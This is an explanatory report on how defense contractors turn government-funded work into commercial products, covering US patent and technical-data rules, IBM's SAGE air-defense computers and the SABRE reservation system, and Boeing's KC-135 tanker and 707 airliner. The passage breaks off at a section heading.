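# Commercial spinoffs by defense contractors from government-funded programs

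## How a government program can lead to a commercial product

A government that wants something new, such as a radar network or a jet tanker, usually hires a private firm to develop it. The firm gains designs, test results, engineers who have solved problems no one had faced before, perhaps a large stock of machine tools, and normally a profit. Eventually the firm notices that airlines or banks would pay for something similar. The government then has to decide whether the firm may sell what it learned, and on what terms.

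In this report, a spinoff is a commercial product that draws on technology, skills, tooling or money from a government program. (Business reporters also use the word for a company that separates from its parent.) The standard American examples date from the 1950s and early 1960s. IBM worked on computers for air defense and then built a reservation system for an airline, and Boeing built the KC-135 tanker for the Air Force and the 707 for airlines. The reverse is called spin-on, as when an army buys an ordinary commercial truck and fits it with a military radio. A technology with both military and civilian uses, such as satellite navigation, is called dual-use and can move in either direction.

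The question of what contractors may sell commercially has returned because of proposals for one government, or several jointly, to hire private AI labs as contractors on a public AI project. The labs would remain separate firms with their own customers, so someone would have to decide which of the project's results they could sell.

### The parties and their contracts

The agency wants what it ordered and would rather not pay for it twice. The contractor wants a fee for the work and a product it can later sell commercially. Subcontractors, who design many of the components, want the same. Firms that lost the competition for the contract, or never entered it, may later face a rival product that taxpayers helped to develop.

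An agency can itself benefit from letting a contractor sell a commercial version of its product. A firm that expects private customers may bid less for the government's work, and a factory that serves both kinds of buyer spreads its fixed costs over more units. But the agency may worry that secrets will leak, or that the contractor will put its best people on the commercial version.

How the agency pays affects who bears the risk that the work will cost more than expected. Under a cost-type contract, the agency repays the contractor's allowable costs, usually with a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Suppose both sides expect a new radar to cost $100 million to develop, but it costs $130 million. Under a cost-type contract, the agency covers the extra $30 million, provided the costs are allowable. Under a fixed-price contract set at $100 million,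 the contractor covers it, and a firm may knowingly take on such a loss if it expects to recover it through commercial sales. Firms also have overhead, meaning costs that belong to no single contract, such as those of the head office or a general research laboratory. They spread these costs over all their work, so government contracts cover part of them.

### Who owns what the contractor invents

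In the United States, the contractor usually owns its inventions, and the government may use them without paying royalties. The standard wording is *52.227-11 Patent Rights-Ownership by the Contractor* (2014), a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR (DFARS) has a similar clause for large businesses, *252.227-7038 Patent Rights—Ownership by the Contractor (Large Business)* (2012). Under either clause, the contractor may keep title worldwide to every "subject invention", and the government receives a permanent, nonexclusive licence to use the invention or have others use it on the government's behalf.

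A subject invention is one that the contractor either conceived or first got to work while performing the contract. If a firm thinks of a new antenna in its own laboratory but first builds a working one under an Air Force contract, the government gets its licence. If the firm conceives and builds a better antenna with its own money two years after the contract ends, the government gets no licence, however much the engineers learned at the Air Force's expense. This rule helps spinoffs, since a commercial product is often a later improvement.

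To keep title to an invention under the DFARS clause, a large firm must disclose it to the agency within two months of the inventor's written report to the firm's patent staff, or within six months of the firm becoming aware of it, whichever comes first. The firm then has eight months to choose whether to keep title (the general FAR clause allows two years) and another year to file for a patent. A firm that misses the disclosure or election deadline can lose title to the agency. For three years after the final payment, defense officials may also read the firm's laboratory notebooks to look for inventions it should have reported. While the work is under way, the contracting officer can withhold up to $50,000 or 5 percent of the contract, whichever is less, for poor reporting. The final payment has to wait until all the disclosures are in.

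Ownership also comes with a few strings:

- The agency has "march-in rights", which means it can in certain circumstances require the owner to license the invention to others.
- The owner may not give anyone an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States unless that licensee agrees to manufacture substantially there. The agency can waive this.
- A large defense contractor that licenses the invention must arrange to avoid royalty charges on government purchases, and refund any that it receives.

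None of these conditions stops the contractor from selling to private customers, and neither clause gives the government a share of the proceeds, although the Pentagon did for a long time charge for some commercial sales under separate rules. If anything, the clauses encourage commercial use. The agency can ask every year what the firm has done with the invention, including the date of first commercial sale, and the policy behind the clauses favors bringing inventions to market over leaving patents unused.

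There are exceptions. The current text of Part 27 of the FAR allows a contracting officer to use a different clause, with government ownership, in four situations:

- the contractor has no place of business in the United States or is under a foreign government's control;
- the agency head finds that "exceptional circumstances" make it better to restrict the contractor's title;
- an intelligence authority decides that the security of its activities requires it;
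- the contract includes running an Energy Department facility devoted mainly to nuclear weapons or naval reactors.

Even when the government takes title, the contractor can ask for greater rights in a particular invention. Contractors generally keep title under defense contracts, but for large firms that work for the Energy Department or NASA, the FAR defers to those agencies' own procedures. By statute, the government takes title to those firms' inventions unless the agency waives it.

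The rules are also being rewritten. Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have worked from interim text, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which keeps the instruction to use the large-business clause and leaves contractor ownership as the default. The FAR Council published a formal proposal for Part 27 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19. It gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

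### Drawings, test results and software

Much of what a contractor learns is never patented. It is recorded in drawings, test reports and source code, and the government's rights to these depend mainly on who paid for the development. Broadly, if the government paid for all of it, the government gets "unlimited rights" and may give the material to anyone for any purpose, including a competitor's commercial product. If the contractor paid for all of it, the government may use the material internally but, with narrow exceptions, may not share it with others. If both paid, the government commonly gets "government purpose rights". As DoD defines them, these allow the government to give the material to another company for government work, including a competing bid, but not for commercial use.

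Whether development counts as privately funded depends partly on accounting. It counts as private if the firm charged the cost to overhead, even though government contracts reimburse part of that overhead. But if a firm runs over budget on a fixed-price contract, the extra cost of finishing the job does not count toward deciding whose money paid for development. In the radar example, this rule excludes the overrun even though the contractor put in $30 million of its own money. A dollar of research charged to overhead can therefore give the firm more control over the result than a dollar of its own spent on an overrun.

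### Four channels from program to product

Besides the patents and data that contracts cover, a military program can help a commercial product in ways that no contract mentions, and people disagree about how much this help is worth. In *Eisenhower versus the Spin-off Story*, the political scientist Eugene Gholz (2011) examines one such disagreement, about the Cold War. President Eisenhower warned in his farewell address that the military-industrial complex might dominate American research, leaving less room for commercial innovation. Some analysts later argued nearly the opposite, that military spending in the 1950s was a crucial source of American strength in high technology. Testing their claim requires knowing what supposedly passed from military projects to commercial ones. It could have been money or technology, and either could have passed at the level of the plant or the whole firm,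 which gives four possible channels.

A military program can lower the cost of making a commercial product in two ways. The first is shared tooling. If the Army has paid for the presses that stamp a truck's frame, and the contractor may also use them for a civilian truck, sales of the civilian truck need not cover the cost of the presses. The second is learning by repetition. Workers get faster as they build more of the same thing, and the classic rule of thumb for airframes is that each doubling of total output cuts the labor per unit by 20 percent. If the first military aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the hundredth takes about 23,000. If half of the work on a new civilian aircraft is the same, the firm's first civilian aircraft then takes roughly 61,000 hours (half of 23,000 plus half of 100,000), while a newcomer would need 100,000. The saving depends on how much of the work is shared, so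 most of it disappears if the two aircraft look alike but have few parts in common.

Most people think of a spinoff as technology moving between projects at a plant, where an invention made for a military project is used in a commercial one. For example, a company might develop a seal that keeps salt water out of a naval radio and then fit the same seal to radios for fishing boats. The patent clauses apply directly to such inventions.

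Income from a government program can help a firm develop a commercial product that has nothing in common with its defense work. Steady income from missile contracts, for example, can pay for the development of a farm tractor or reassure a bank that lends for it. The contracts also spread the firm's risk, because defense orders and tractor sales rarely slump in the same year. Patent clauses do not cover this kind of support, and it is hard to trace afterwards because missile profits cannot be distinguished from the firm's other money.

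Technology at the firm is the knowledge that stays with its people and organization. A team that has spent five years designing a military radar knows how to divide up a large design and which tests catch faults early. The firm can assign that team to a weather radar even if no part or patent carries over. Design teams are expensive to assemble, so the firm also benefits when a military contract keeps one together between commercial projects.

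Each of these channels can also hurt the commercial business. A shared factory may have to put the military order first. An invention made to survive combat may be too heavy or too expensive for civilian buyers. Defense work can occupy managers and the best designers, and a team used to a customer who pays for performance may be slow to learn to design for a low price. Gholz finds that the military's huge investment in jets both helped and hurt commercial aviation, so listing what carried over is not enough to show whether the military work helped on balance.

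### When a channel gives a firm an edge

A government program improves a firm's competitive position only if the firm benefits more than its rivals do. In the aircraft example, the contractor needed 61,000 hours for its first civilian aircraft. If its main rival has also built a hundred military aircraft, with as much in common with its own civilian design, the rival needs 61,000 hours too and the contractor has no advantage. Airlines may still get cheaper aircraft. Gholz makes this kind of comparison between the 707 and jetliners from Douglas and Convair, which also did military work.

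The channels differ in how easily rivals can get the same benefit. A patent is the most secure while it lasts. The government's licence lets a rival use the invention on government work, but the owner can still refuse to allow commercial use. Technical data is less protected where the government has unlimited rights, because the agency may give it to rivals. A competitor can gain experience by hiring the engineers who have it. A contractor keeps the cash it earns from a program, but a rival with a rich parent company or patient shareholders may have plenty of money without a government contract.

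Whether a government program gives a company a competitive advantage also depends on the rival. If all American aircraft makers benefited equally from military work, Boeing gained no advantage over Douglas, but both may have gained one over a European maker that had no comparable contracts. Europeans could then fairly complain about the program.

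## IBM's SAGE air defense computers and the SABRE reservation system

In the 1950s IBM built the computers for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a system that let the US Air Force watch for Soviet bombers. In the early 1960s it built SABRE, a seat reservation system, for American Airlines. Both systems collected information from distant places over telephone lines and responded within seconds, and SABRE drew on SAGE. Some accounts also credit SAGE with turning IBM from a maker of punch-card machines into the leading computer company, but the evidence for that is weaker.

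### What SAGE did and who built it

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force wanted warning of an attack by air. Radar could detect the bombers, but it produced a constant stream of readings that someone had to turn into a picture officers could act on. Doing this required a computer that worked in "real time", finishing each calculation while the answer was still useful. The closest existing machine was Whirlwind, an experimental computer that Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had begun for a Navy flight simulator. The economist Kenneth Flamm writes in *Military Roots*, a chapter of his history *Creating the Computer*, that the Air Force began funding Whirlwind just as the Navy was losing patience with the cost.

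The plan for SAGE divided the United States into 24 sectors, each with a "direction center". Radar stations sent the positions of aircraft to the center by telephone line. The center's computer combined these positions into a picture of the sector's airspace and showed it on more than a hundred consoles, where operators could select an aircraft by aiming a light gun at the screen. The computer calculated how best to use fighters and missiles, but people decided whether to use them, which is why the system was called "semi-automatic". Three "combat centers" supervised the direction centers and pooled their information.

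The fullest account of who did what comes from Mancke, Fisher and McKie (1980), in *Historical Narrative The 1950s*, which the three economists wrote for IBM's defense in a federal antitrust suit. They divide the main work as follows:

- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the overall system and wrote the first air defense programs.
- IBM designed, manufactured, installed and maintained the computers, and trained the Air Force to operate them.
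- Burroughs made the equipment that prepared radar data for the telephone lines.
- Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the centers, coordinated the other contractors and made the modems.
- The System Development Corporation (SDC), a division of the RAND Corporation until 1956, refined and extended MIT's programs.

IBM says SAGE cost around $8 billion in total and was fully deployed in 1963. By then the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, which SAGE could not intercept. Les Earnest, an engineer on the project, later called it "a great peacetime defense system" in a lecture quoted in *History of Computing #1* from Dr. Dobb's. The work had commercial value whether or not SAGE could have stopped an attack.

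### IBM's contracts, revenue and staff

MIT considered RCA, Raytheon, Remington Rand, Sylvania and IBM for the computers. In October 1952 it chose IBM, at first only as a subcontractor to help with a preliminary specification. The Air Force gave IBM a prime contract for the detailed design in April 1953, then ordered two prototypes that September and production in February 1954.

IBM won the SAGE contract largely because of its existing manufacturing ability. Cuthbert Hurd, who directed applied science at IBM, testified that MIT believed the company could mass-produce a reliable machine. People at MIT thought less of IBM's electronics. "IBM seemed awful stupid to us," recalled Norman Taylor, one of Forrester's managers, as quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing*. MIT's engineers flew daily between Boston and IBM's project in Poughkeepsie, New York, to work with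 IBM's staff. In effect, the Air Force was paying IBM to learn from the most advanced computer group in the country.

Hurd remembered IBM's managers worrying that the contract would pull key engineers away from the company's first commercial computers, and that the Air Force might cancel it after IBM had built a new factory. Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's president, went ahead anyway and agreed to build the factory on a handshake from Forrester.

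Dr. Dobb's puts IBM's revenue from SAGE at about $500 million. IBM's page gives a price of $30 million for each of 56 computers, which would total nearly $1.7 billion. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the $30 million includes equipment from other contractors, so the lower one is safer to use.

IBM also reports that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its *computing* revenue between 1952 and 1955. Some retellings wrongly apply this figure to all of IBM's income. That income still came mainly from punch-card machines, a market in which IBM had a share of about 90 percent, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. Computing was a small business by comparison. By 1954, IBM had built only nineteen of its first commercial computer, the 701. At the rent Flamm gives, $20,000 a month each, they would have earned less than $5 million a year in total. Over the 1950s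 as a whole, SAGE and work on the B-52 bomber together supplied more than half of IBM's domestic computing revenue. Mancke, Fisher and McKie take that figure from IBM's sworn answers to the court.

IBM had about 300 full-time staff on SAGE at the end of 1953 and more than 7,000 by 1958.

### What moved into IBM's commercial computers

IBM expected its work on SAGE to help its commercial business. In a 1954 internal analysis, the manager of its SAGE program and his predecessor predicted that the program would contribute directly to commercial products, save IBM research money and give it an advantage over competitors. They warned that a rival with the contract might force IBM "into a relatively secondary position". Program managers have reason to promote their own program, but they wrote this long before the antitrust suit gave anyone a reason to revise the account.

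IBM's most valuable gain from SAGE was magnetic core memory. Earlier computers kept data in cathode ray tubes, which were unreliable, or in tubes of mercury, which were slow. A core memory keeps each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, magnetized one way for a 1 and the other for a 0. The rings sit in a grid, with one wire running through each row and another through each column. To change a ring, the computer sends half the necessary current along its row and half along its column, and only the ring where they cross receives enough to flip. A 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 rings therefore needs only 64 wires to select any ring. Whirlwind first demonstrated the method with a grid of this size in August 1953, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*.

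IBM worked out how to manufacture core memory for SAGE, partly automating the threading and testing and producing millions of rings with uniform properties. The Air Force clearly paid for work that IBM had been unwilling to fund itself. Smith (1980), in *An Interview with R. Blair Smith*, recalled a sales forecast of about 25 machines for the 702, IBM's first large business computer. He thought one reason IBM left core memory out of the 702 was that developing it did not seem worth the expense. With SAGE covering much of that expense, IBM put core memory into the 704 and 705, both announced in 1954. The first commercial unit held 4,096 words and rented for $6,100 a month.

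IBM also learned from SAGE how to keep a computer running around the clock. Each direction center had two complete machines. One monitored the airspace while the other stood by, receiving constant updates so that it could take over within seconds. According to Dr. Dobb's, this limited downtime to one to ten hours a year, when other vacuum-tube computers lost about a month to maintenance. Designers of later commercial systems often copied the arrangement.

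IBM's benefits from SAGE were more mixed in sending data over telephone lines. The company gained experience in running one system across many sites, but MIT designed the modems, and Western Electric made them after IBM turned down the job. Robert Crago, who managed IBM's SAGE program, regretted the decision and testified that AT&T had "benefited tremendously" from the work.

Several thousand of the engineers, programmers and maintenance staff whom IBM hired for SAGE brought their experience to the company's other computers. Perry Crawford, whose name comes up often in histories of SABRE, had instead advised Forrester on Whirlwind while working for the Navy, and he joined IBM's product planning group in 1952. IBM could have hired him and gained his knowledge without the SAGE contract.

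In its current account, IBM also traces tape storage and the programming language Fortran to SAGE. The claim about tape is doubtful because Flamm describes an IBM project, the Tape Processing Machine, that began in 1949, before SAGE. IBM wrote Fortran for its 704 computer, so SAGE contributed to it indirectly at most.

### The fight over the core memory patent

IBM could make core memories by the million, but it did not own the invention. Flamm, drawing on Emerson Pugh's history of computer memory, notes that several groups, including one at IBM, were developing cores in the early 1950s. The Computer History Museum lists four people who filed for patents: Frederick Viehe, a Los Angeles street inspector, in 1947; the Harvard physicist An Wang in 1949; Jan Rajchman of RCA in 1950; and Forrester in 1951.

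IBM bought Wang's patent for $500,000. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 4th* dates the sale to March 1956, although some accounts put it in 1955. Forrester's patent, which covered the grid that lets a few wires control many rings, was a bigger problem. The patent office granted it on February 28, 1956, according to History of Information's *Jay Forrester Invents Three-Dimensional Magnetic-Core Memory for Installation on the Whirlwind I*. Forrester had assigned his rights to MIT.

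IBM spent years challenging the patent. MIT searched purchase orders, telephone bills, travel vouchers and laboratory notebooks to establish when Forrester had the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jay Forrester filed the first practical RAM patent 75 years ago* (2026). RCA eventually withdrew its rival claim, and in 1964 IBM paid MIT $13 million, the largest patent settlement until then. Forrester received $1.5 million of it. RCA settled a parallel suit for a "substantially smaller amount", according to The Harvard Crimson's *IBM Paying MIT in Patent Dispute*.

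IBM had to pay for patent rights to sell businesses the kind of core memory it had built for the Air Force. The two patents together cost only $13.5 million, less than 3 percent of the $500 million IBM took in from SAGE.

The patents did not keep rivals out, either. RCA delivered a computer with some core memory in 1956. In January of that year, IBM had settled an antitrust suit partly by agreeing to license its own patents to competitors at reasonable royalties. Whatever lead IBM had in core memory came mostly from its manufacturing experience, which competitors could not license.

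### SABRE, from a chance meeting to full operation

American Airlines already had a reservations machine, the Reservisor, from Teleregister. *American Automates Reservations and Ticketing, Part Two* (2015) describes how Charles Amman, an analyst at the airline, had broken a booking down into steps, starting with checking for a free seat and then adjusting the number left. The Reservisor kept count of the seats but could not record who had booked them, so agents wrote passengers' details on cards. Their mistakes left some flights oversold and others with empty seats.

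In the summer of 1953 Blair Smith, an IBM salesman, was flying from Los Angeles to New York for a class on the 702 computer. He sat next to C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, and told him that a new computer might be able to hold each passenger's name, itinerary and telephone number along with the seat count. C. R. Smith asked him to visit the reservation center at LaGuardia Airport and write a letter with his recommendation. Blair Smith wrote back proposing joint research, with American supplying the knowledge of airlines and IBM the knowledge of computers.

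The research took five years. Crawford and others worked with American's staff on what the system should do, and Smith thought their plans held up well. But IBM had no computer big enough, no suitable disk storage and no terminals.

Around September 1958, Vin Learson, a senior IBM executive, put Blair Smith in charge and told him to find out whether the system would sell. Smith feared that IBM had designed something only American Airlines could use, so he started joint studies with Pan American and Delta before closing the first sale. American's finance and sales departments then spent three months arguing over how much money the system would save. Blair Smith began drinking coffee underneath the airline's offices, waiting for C. R. Smith. When C. R. Smith came in, Blair Smith told him that both companies were losing money while his staff argued. The airline asked for a letter of intent the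 following Monday.

Accounts of SABRE give conflicting dates mainly because they refer to different events. *The Problem That Built an Industry*, a popular retelling, dates the formal partnership to 1959, which may be when the letter of intent was signed, though Smith gives no date for it. The contract came later. Smith still had a letter from Learson, dated July 5, 1961, congratulating him on completing the negotiations. Smith also told his interviewer that he believed the system went live in 1961, but that is hard to accept because, by his own account, installation followed the contract. The Computer History Museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system* says it became operational in 1964, which fits the other evidence much better. It also notes that SABRE was not the first computerized reservation system.

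The costs can be reconciled in a similar way. IBM's *Sabre* puts American's commitment to "a joint research and development effort" at roughly $40 million. Smith remembered an order of $28.5 million, perhaps $30 million by the end, and made clear that this covered only IBM's equipment. American also had to pay for a new building in Briarcliff Manor, New York, communication lines, training and extensive programming, which could easily account for the other $10 million or so. If so, $40 million is a reasonable figure for the whole project, but most of it bought equipment and should not count as research.

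The first SABRE installation had about 1,500 terminals. By the mid-1960s the system handled 7,500 reservations an hour, and IBM says the time for each fell from an average of 90 minutes to several seconds.

### What SABRE took from SAGE and what it did not

IBM's Blair Smith called SAGE "the only precedent we had". IBM code-named the airline project SABER in imitation of the name SAGE, and American Airlines later changed the spelling to SABRE. The project mainly adopted SAGE's general design, in which many people at distant terminals share one central computer and get an answer while they wait. SABRE also had a second computer on standby.

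American Airlines ran SABRE on the IBM 7090, from the company's commercial line, rather than on the SAGE computer, a vacuum-tube machine that weighed 250 tons. For their reservation systems, Pan American chose the 7080 because it wanted to do accounting on the standby machine, and Delta took the cheaper 7074. Flamm traces the design of IBM's scientific computers, including the 7000 series, to a machine that John von Neumann built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Army and Navy had helped pay for von Neumann's machine, so the 7090 had a military ancestor separate from SAGE.

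IBM had to develop much of the other equipment for the airline. Its engineers in San Jose first offered a small disk file, but Smith objected that he would need forty of them in one room and that some would always be out of order. He kept pressing until they produced what became the IBM 1301, which IBM then sold to other customers. The terminals were new, and the method of sending signals apparently was too. Smith recalled, while warning that his memory might be wrong, that IBM's engineers developed a better method than AT&T's and then taught it to AT&T.

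Smith learned from SABRE never to pioneer a method and a technology in the same system, which suggests that SAGE had not supplied the technology ready-made. The work continued after American's system. When IBM moved its customers to the new System/360 family of computers, it had to write a new control program, PARS, and this was the version that became a general product for airlines.

### Did SAGE make IBM?

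The argument that SAGE helped IBM commercially rests on timing. IBM's 702 was struggling against Remington Rand's UNIVAC, the best-known computer of the day, when core memory from SAGE made the 704 and 705 possible. History of Computer Communications adds that the program pushed IBM to build factories and train thousands of workers before anyone else did. Watson said he had never worked harder for a sale than for the SAGE contract.

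IBM was already in the computer business when MIT chose it for SAGE. Ralph Palmer, who had worked on codebreaking machines for the Navy during World War II, was building up an electronics group at IBM from the late 1940s, and it more than doubled in size in 1949. IBM demonstrated the 701 computer in the spring of 1952, months before it had any part in SAGE. It paid for the 701 with its own money, partly so that it would own any patents.

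The 650, a smaller business computer that IBM announced in 1953 and that stored data on a magnetic drum, is even harder to credit to SAGE. IBM sold more than a thousand 650s, compared with nineteen 701s. History of Computer Communications credits the 704 with making IBM the technological leader, but quotes a judgment that the 650 had changed IBM's image to that of "the leader in the industry".

Even without SAGE, IBM would still have had plenty of help from federal customers. The 701 began as a "Defense Calculator" for the Korean War, and IBM's Washington office helped launch the 650 by pledging to sell fifty of them to government users.

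IBM also had a sales force that already knew the businesses most likely to buy a computer. Most of these customers did not know how to program one, so IBM sent people to help them. Mancke, Fisher and McKie emphasize this advantage, though as economists working for IBM's legal defense they had reason to. Their best evidence is a 1954 complaint by a competitor, UNIVAC co-inventor John Mauchly, that Remington Rand was not matching the manpower IBM put into helping its customers. *Computing the American Way* calls the office machine industry "far and away" the computer industry's most important antecedent, and notes that IBM, Burroughs, Remington Rand and National Cash Register all came out of it.

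The money IBM earned from SAGE probably mattered less than the knowledge it gained. Dr. Dobb's suggests that IBM might not have been able to afford System/360 without the money. But the $500 million from SAGE was revenue, and IBM must have spent most of it on the work. Even a 10 percent profit would have left only $50 million, or one percent of the $5 billion that IBM says it gambled on System/360.

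The other SAGE contractors are a useful check because they worked on the same program, but none gained a comparable lead in commercial computers. Burroughs, like IBM, was an office machine company with its own customers. Flamm finds that its first solid success in computers was the Burroughs 205, which it acquired in 1956 by buying the California firm ElectroData. Burroughs later won the first contract for TWA's reservation system, but by Smith's account IBM took over most of that work after a couple of years.

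Western Electric profited from modems. Its parent, AT&T, could not have turned SAGE into a commercial computer business because a 1956 antitrust settlement largely confined the company to regulated telephone service and government work.

SDC is the most striking case, because it had as much expertise as anyone but no product in which to sell it. Baum claims in *The System Builders*, the company's own history, that SDC's seven hundred programmers in the mid-1950s outnumbered all rival staffs combined. SDC also trained thousands of the country's first programmers. But it was an Air Force-sponsored nonprofit and did not become a profit-making company until 1969. It also had little to sell, because computer makers in the 1950s gave software away with their machines and users exchanged programs freely. George Mueller, who became SDC's president in the 1970s, admitted that for most of its history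 the company could not take full advantage of the software it had developed.

The comparison is limited because only IBM had the job of making large general-purpose computers in quantity, so the results at Burroughs or SDC do not show what another computer maker would have done with IBM's contract. Remington Rand would be the best test. It was on MIT's list in 1952, it had its own punch-card business, and the UNIVAC had made it the market leader. With the SAGE contract, it would have had the core memory factory and the thousands of trained engineers, while IBM would have had to pay for its own.

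IBM might well have won even without SAGE, given its 650 computer and sales force. Sperry Rand, Remington Rand's successor, won United Airlines' first reservations order without a SAGE computer contract, although IBM had not competed freely for that order. IBM's lawyers had told Blair Smith to stay away from United, Teleregister's largest remaining customer, because they feared that taking the account would bankrupt Teleregister and bring another antitrust suit.

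## Boeing's KC-135 tanker and 707 airliner

The KC-135 is a jet tanker that refuels military aircraft in flight, and the 707 is the airliner that made Boeing the leading maker of passenger jets. Boeing developed both from one prototype, the Model 367-80 or "Dash 80", and built them at Renton, near Seattle. The first tanker flew in August 1956, and the first 707 left the factory in late 1957.

In the popular account, the Air Force in effect paid for the airliner when it bought the tanker. The economists Paul Krugman and Laura Tyson and the business scholar Michael Porter are among those who give this account. Gholz checked it against archives, the trade press of the 1950s and interviews with retired executives, and concluded that military work did not give aircraft makers "a leg up in commercial markets". He makes a good case about the tanker, but it is harder to dismiss the jet bombers Boeing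 built earlier as a source of help for the airliner.

### Who paid for the prototype

Boeing had almost no commercial business in 1952. It had sold only 55 of its latest airliner, the propeller-driven Stratocruiser, and lost money on them, according to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972. In *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board* (1962), a Tax Court decision on how much of its defense profit Boeing could keep, Judge Withey found that about 99 percent of the company's output up to 1952 had gone to the military. Boeing had built the Stratocruiser mainly to keep its experienced engineers and production staff together after the government canceled its wartime contracts.

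Boeing wanted to build a jet tanker to refuel its B-47 jet bomber. The Air Force's existing tanker, Boeing's KC-97, was propeller-driven, so a B-47 had to slow down and descend to take fuel from it, which left both aircraft exposed to attack. Boeing asked the Air Force several times for a contract to develop a jet tanker, but Congress had not funded one. Boeing also expected airlines to want jets before long, so in 1952 it started building a prototype without a military or airline customer.

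Gholz estimates that the prototype cost Boeing about $16 million, while Time's *Jet Albatross* (1961) gives $18 million. Withey found that neither the Air Force nor any airline had paid for any of it. Boeing did the work in a walled-off area it rented in the government's Renton plant.

Boeing tried to pass on part of the cost, first through its taxes. *The Jet Makers* puts the company's effective tax rate at 82 percent because of the Korean War excess-profits tax. In July 1952 the tax office let Boeing deduct its spending on the prototype immediately, although the company had treated three earlier prototypes as long-lived assets. If the 82 percent rate applied to the full $16 million, the deduction saved Boeing about $13 million, and the prototype cost it about $3 million after tax.

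That is a large subsidy, and *The Jet Makers* relies heavily on it to argue that the government indirectly financed the 707. But Boeing's main rival, Douglas Aircraft, faced a 68 percent rate, so a $16 million prototype would have cost Douglas about $5 million after tax, only about $2 million more than it cost Boeing. The tax break was also not specific to the tanker. A refrigerator maker with equally high profits could have deducted the cost of developing a new refrigerator, although Boeing's profits did come from bombers.

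Boeing's second attempt failed. A federal Renegotiation Board could take back defense profits it considered excessive. Boeing spent $1.73 million on the prototype in 1952 and counted nearly all of it as a cost of its defense business, which would have reduced the profit under review. Withey disallowed this. He compared the prototype to a wind tunnel, a tool the company would use for years, and thought Boeing had taken no more than ordinary business risk. His decision concerned excess defense profits and left the tax office's permission for the deduction in place, although *The Jet Makers* describes it as a ruling against the deduction.

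The prototype flew on July 15, 1954. Air & Space Magazine's *Dash 80* calls it "no great engineering gamble", which fits Withey's view. The commercial gamble was larger, since Lockheed won the Air Force's design competition for a jet tanker. Boeing still got a production order because it had already built an acceptable aircraft. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135* (2026), the Air Force did not buy both designs because two fleets would have cost more, complicated the supply of parts, and required every tanker pilot to train on both aircraft.

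Withey found that the Air Force got its jet tanker two years sooner than it would have if Boeing had waited for a contract. Up to this point, private money had helped a military program, so the KC-135 looks more like a spin-on than the source of a spinoff.

### The bargain over tools and experience

Boeing needed the Air Force's consent to build an airliner as well as the tanker. It made most of its products in government-owned plants, and as late as 1957 it owned only 30 percent of its floor space, according to Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957). In 1955 Boeing's president, William Allen, persuaded the Air Force Secretary, Harold Talbott, that making the two aircraft together would save the government money. Boeing's *Early 707 Manufacturing, Fuselage and Wing Mating* notes that airlines began to order the 707 after the Air Force agreed.

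According to Gholz, the Air Force paid 80 percent of the cost of the tooling that the two aircraft shared, and Boeing paid to use those tools for commercial work.

How much this saved Boeing depends on how many tools it could share. Aircraft factories have general machinery, such as presses and lathes, that can make parts for many models. They also have special tooling, such as the jigs that hold a wing in place, built for one model. The Air Force needed a full set of special tooling for the tanker whether or not Boeing ever sold an airliner. Boeing could pay a fee to use those tools for parts that were the same on both aircraft, but it had to buy its own for parts that differed.

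The Air Force estimated that experience building tankers would give Boeing a 15 percent learning advantage on the 707, and tried to bill the company for that advantage. Boeing threatened to bill the Air Force for the prototype in return. Both then dropped their claims.

Boeing had a fair point, since the Air Force had gained two years from an aircraft it had not paid for. The Air Force's 15 percent figure is also surprisingly low, given that it was asking for money and had reason to aim high. If airframe labor falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as the rule of thumb holds, work that was identical on the two aircraft would take about 77 percent less labor after a hundred tankers. If the 15 percent refers to labor on the first airliners, it implies that only about a fifth of the work carried over. Boeing's costs on the B-47 had fallen faster, by about 35 percent with each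 doubling, which would make the implied overlap even smaller.

### How the two aircraft grew apart

The tanker and the airliner look alike, with four engines in pods under swept wings, but their fuselages differ. Lednicer (1999), in the aviation newsgroup post *Re: KC-135R*, gives the width of the upper fuselage as 132 inches for the Dash 80, 144 for the KC-135 and 148 for the 707. Boeing added the last four inches because American Airlines insisted on a wider cabin.

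Frames and floor beams made for a 144-inch fuselage do not fit a 148-inch one. The extra four inches would have kept Boeing from sharing much of the special tooling for the fuselage, although the wings could still have had a good deal in common.

Boeing calls the KC-135 and the 707 "very different airplanes" and denies that either derived from the other. The company has an interest in saying so, because Europeans later complained about its military subsidies, but the planes' measurements support its account.

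The engines also came to differ. The first 707s used a civil version of the tanker's engine, but Boeing soon offered larger engines for long routes.

Sources disagree about whether Boeing built the tanker and the airliner on the same production line. *The Jet Makers* says Talbott agreed in 1955 to production "on the same line", which made the tanker's tooling available for the airliner. Gholz finds that Boeing built the two on separate lines. Both could be right if Allen proposed a single line and the later changes made it impractical. Gholz's account of the outcome should carry more weight because he worked from archives, and because it is hard to see how fuselages of different widths could have been built in the same jigs.

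Timing also limited how much the 707 could gain from the tanker. Boeing began delivering tankers in the first half of 1957, less than a year before the first 707 rolled out. By the rollout, it had settled the airliner's basic design and bought many of the tools. Lessons from building the tanker could still help with later 707s, but by then Boeing was also learning from the 707 itself.

Even so, people in the industry thought the order of events helped Boeing. In 1961 Time wrote that Boeing had an advantage over its rivals because it sold the aircraft to the Air Force first and "got most of its bugs fixed in doing so". *The Jet Makers* also says that Boeing found and fixed nearly all of the early production problems at the government's expense. "Nearly all" seems too strong for two aircraft that differed this much, but problems with a wing or a flight control could easily have shown up on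 the tanker first, and the Air Force would have paid to solve them.

### What the Air Force's priority cost Boeing

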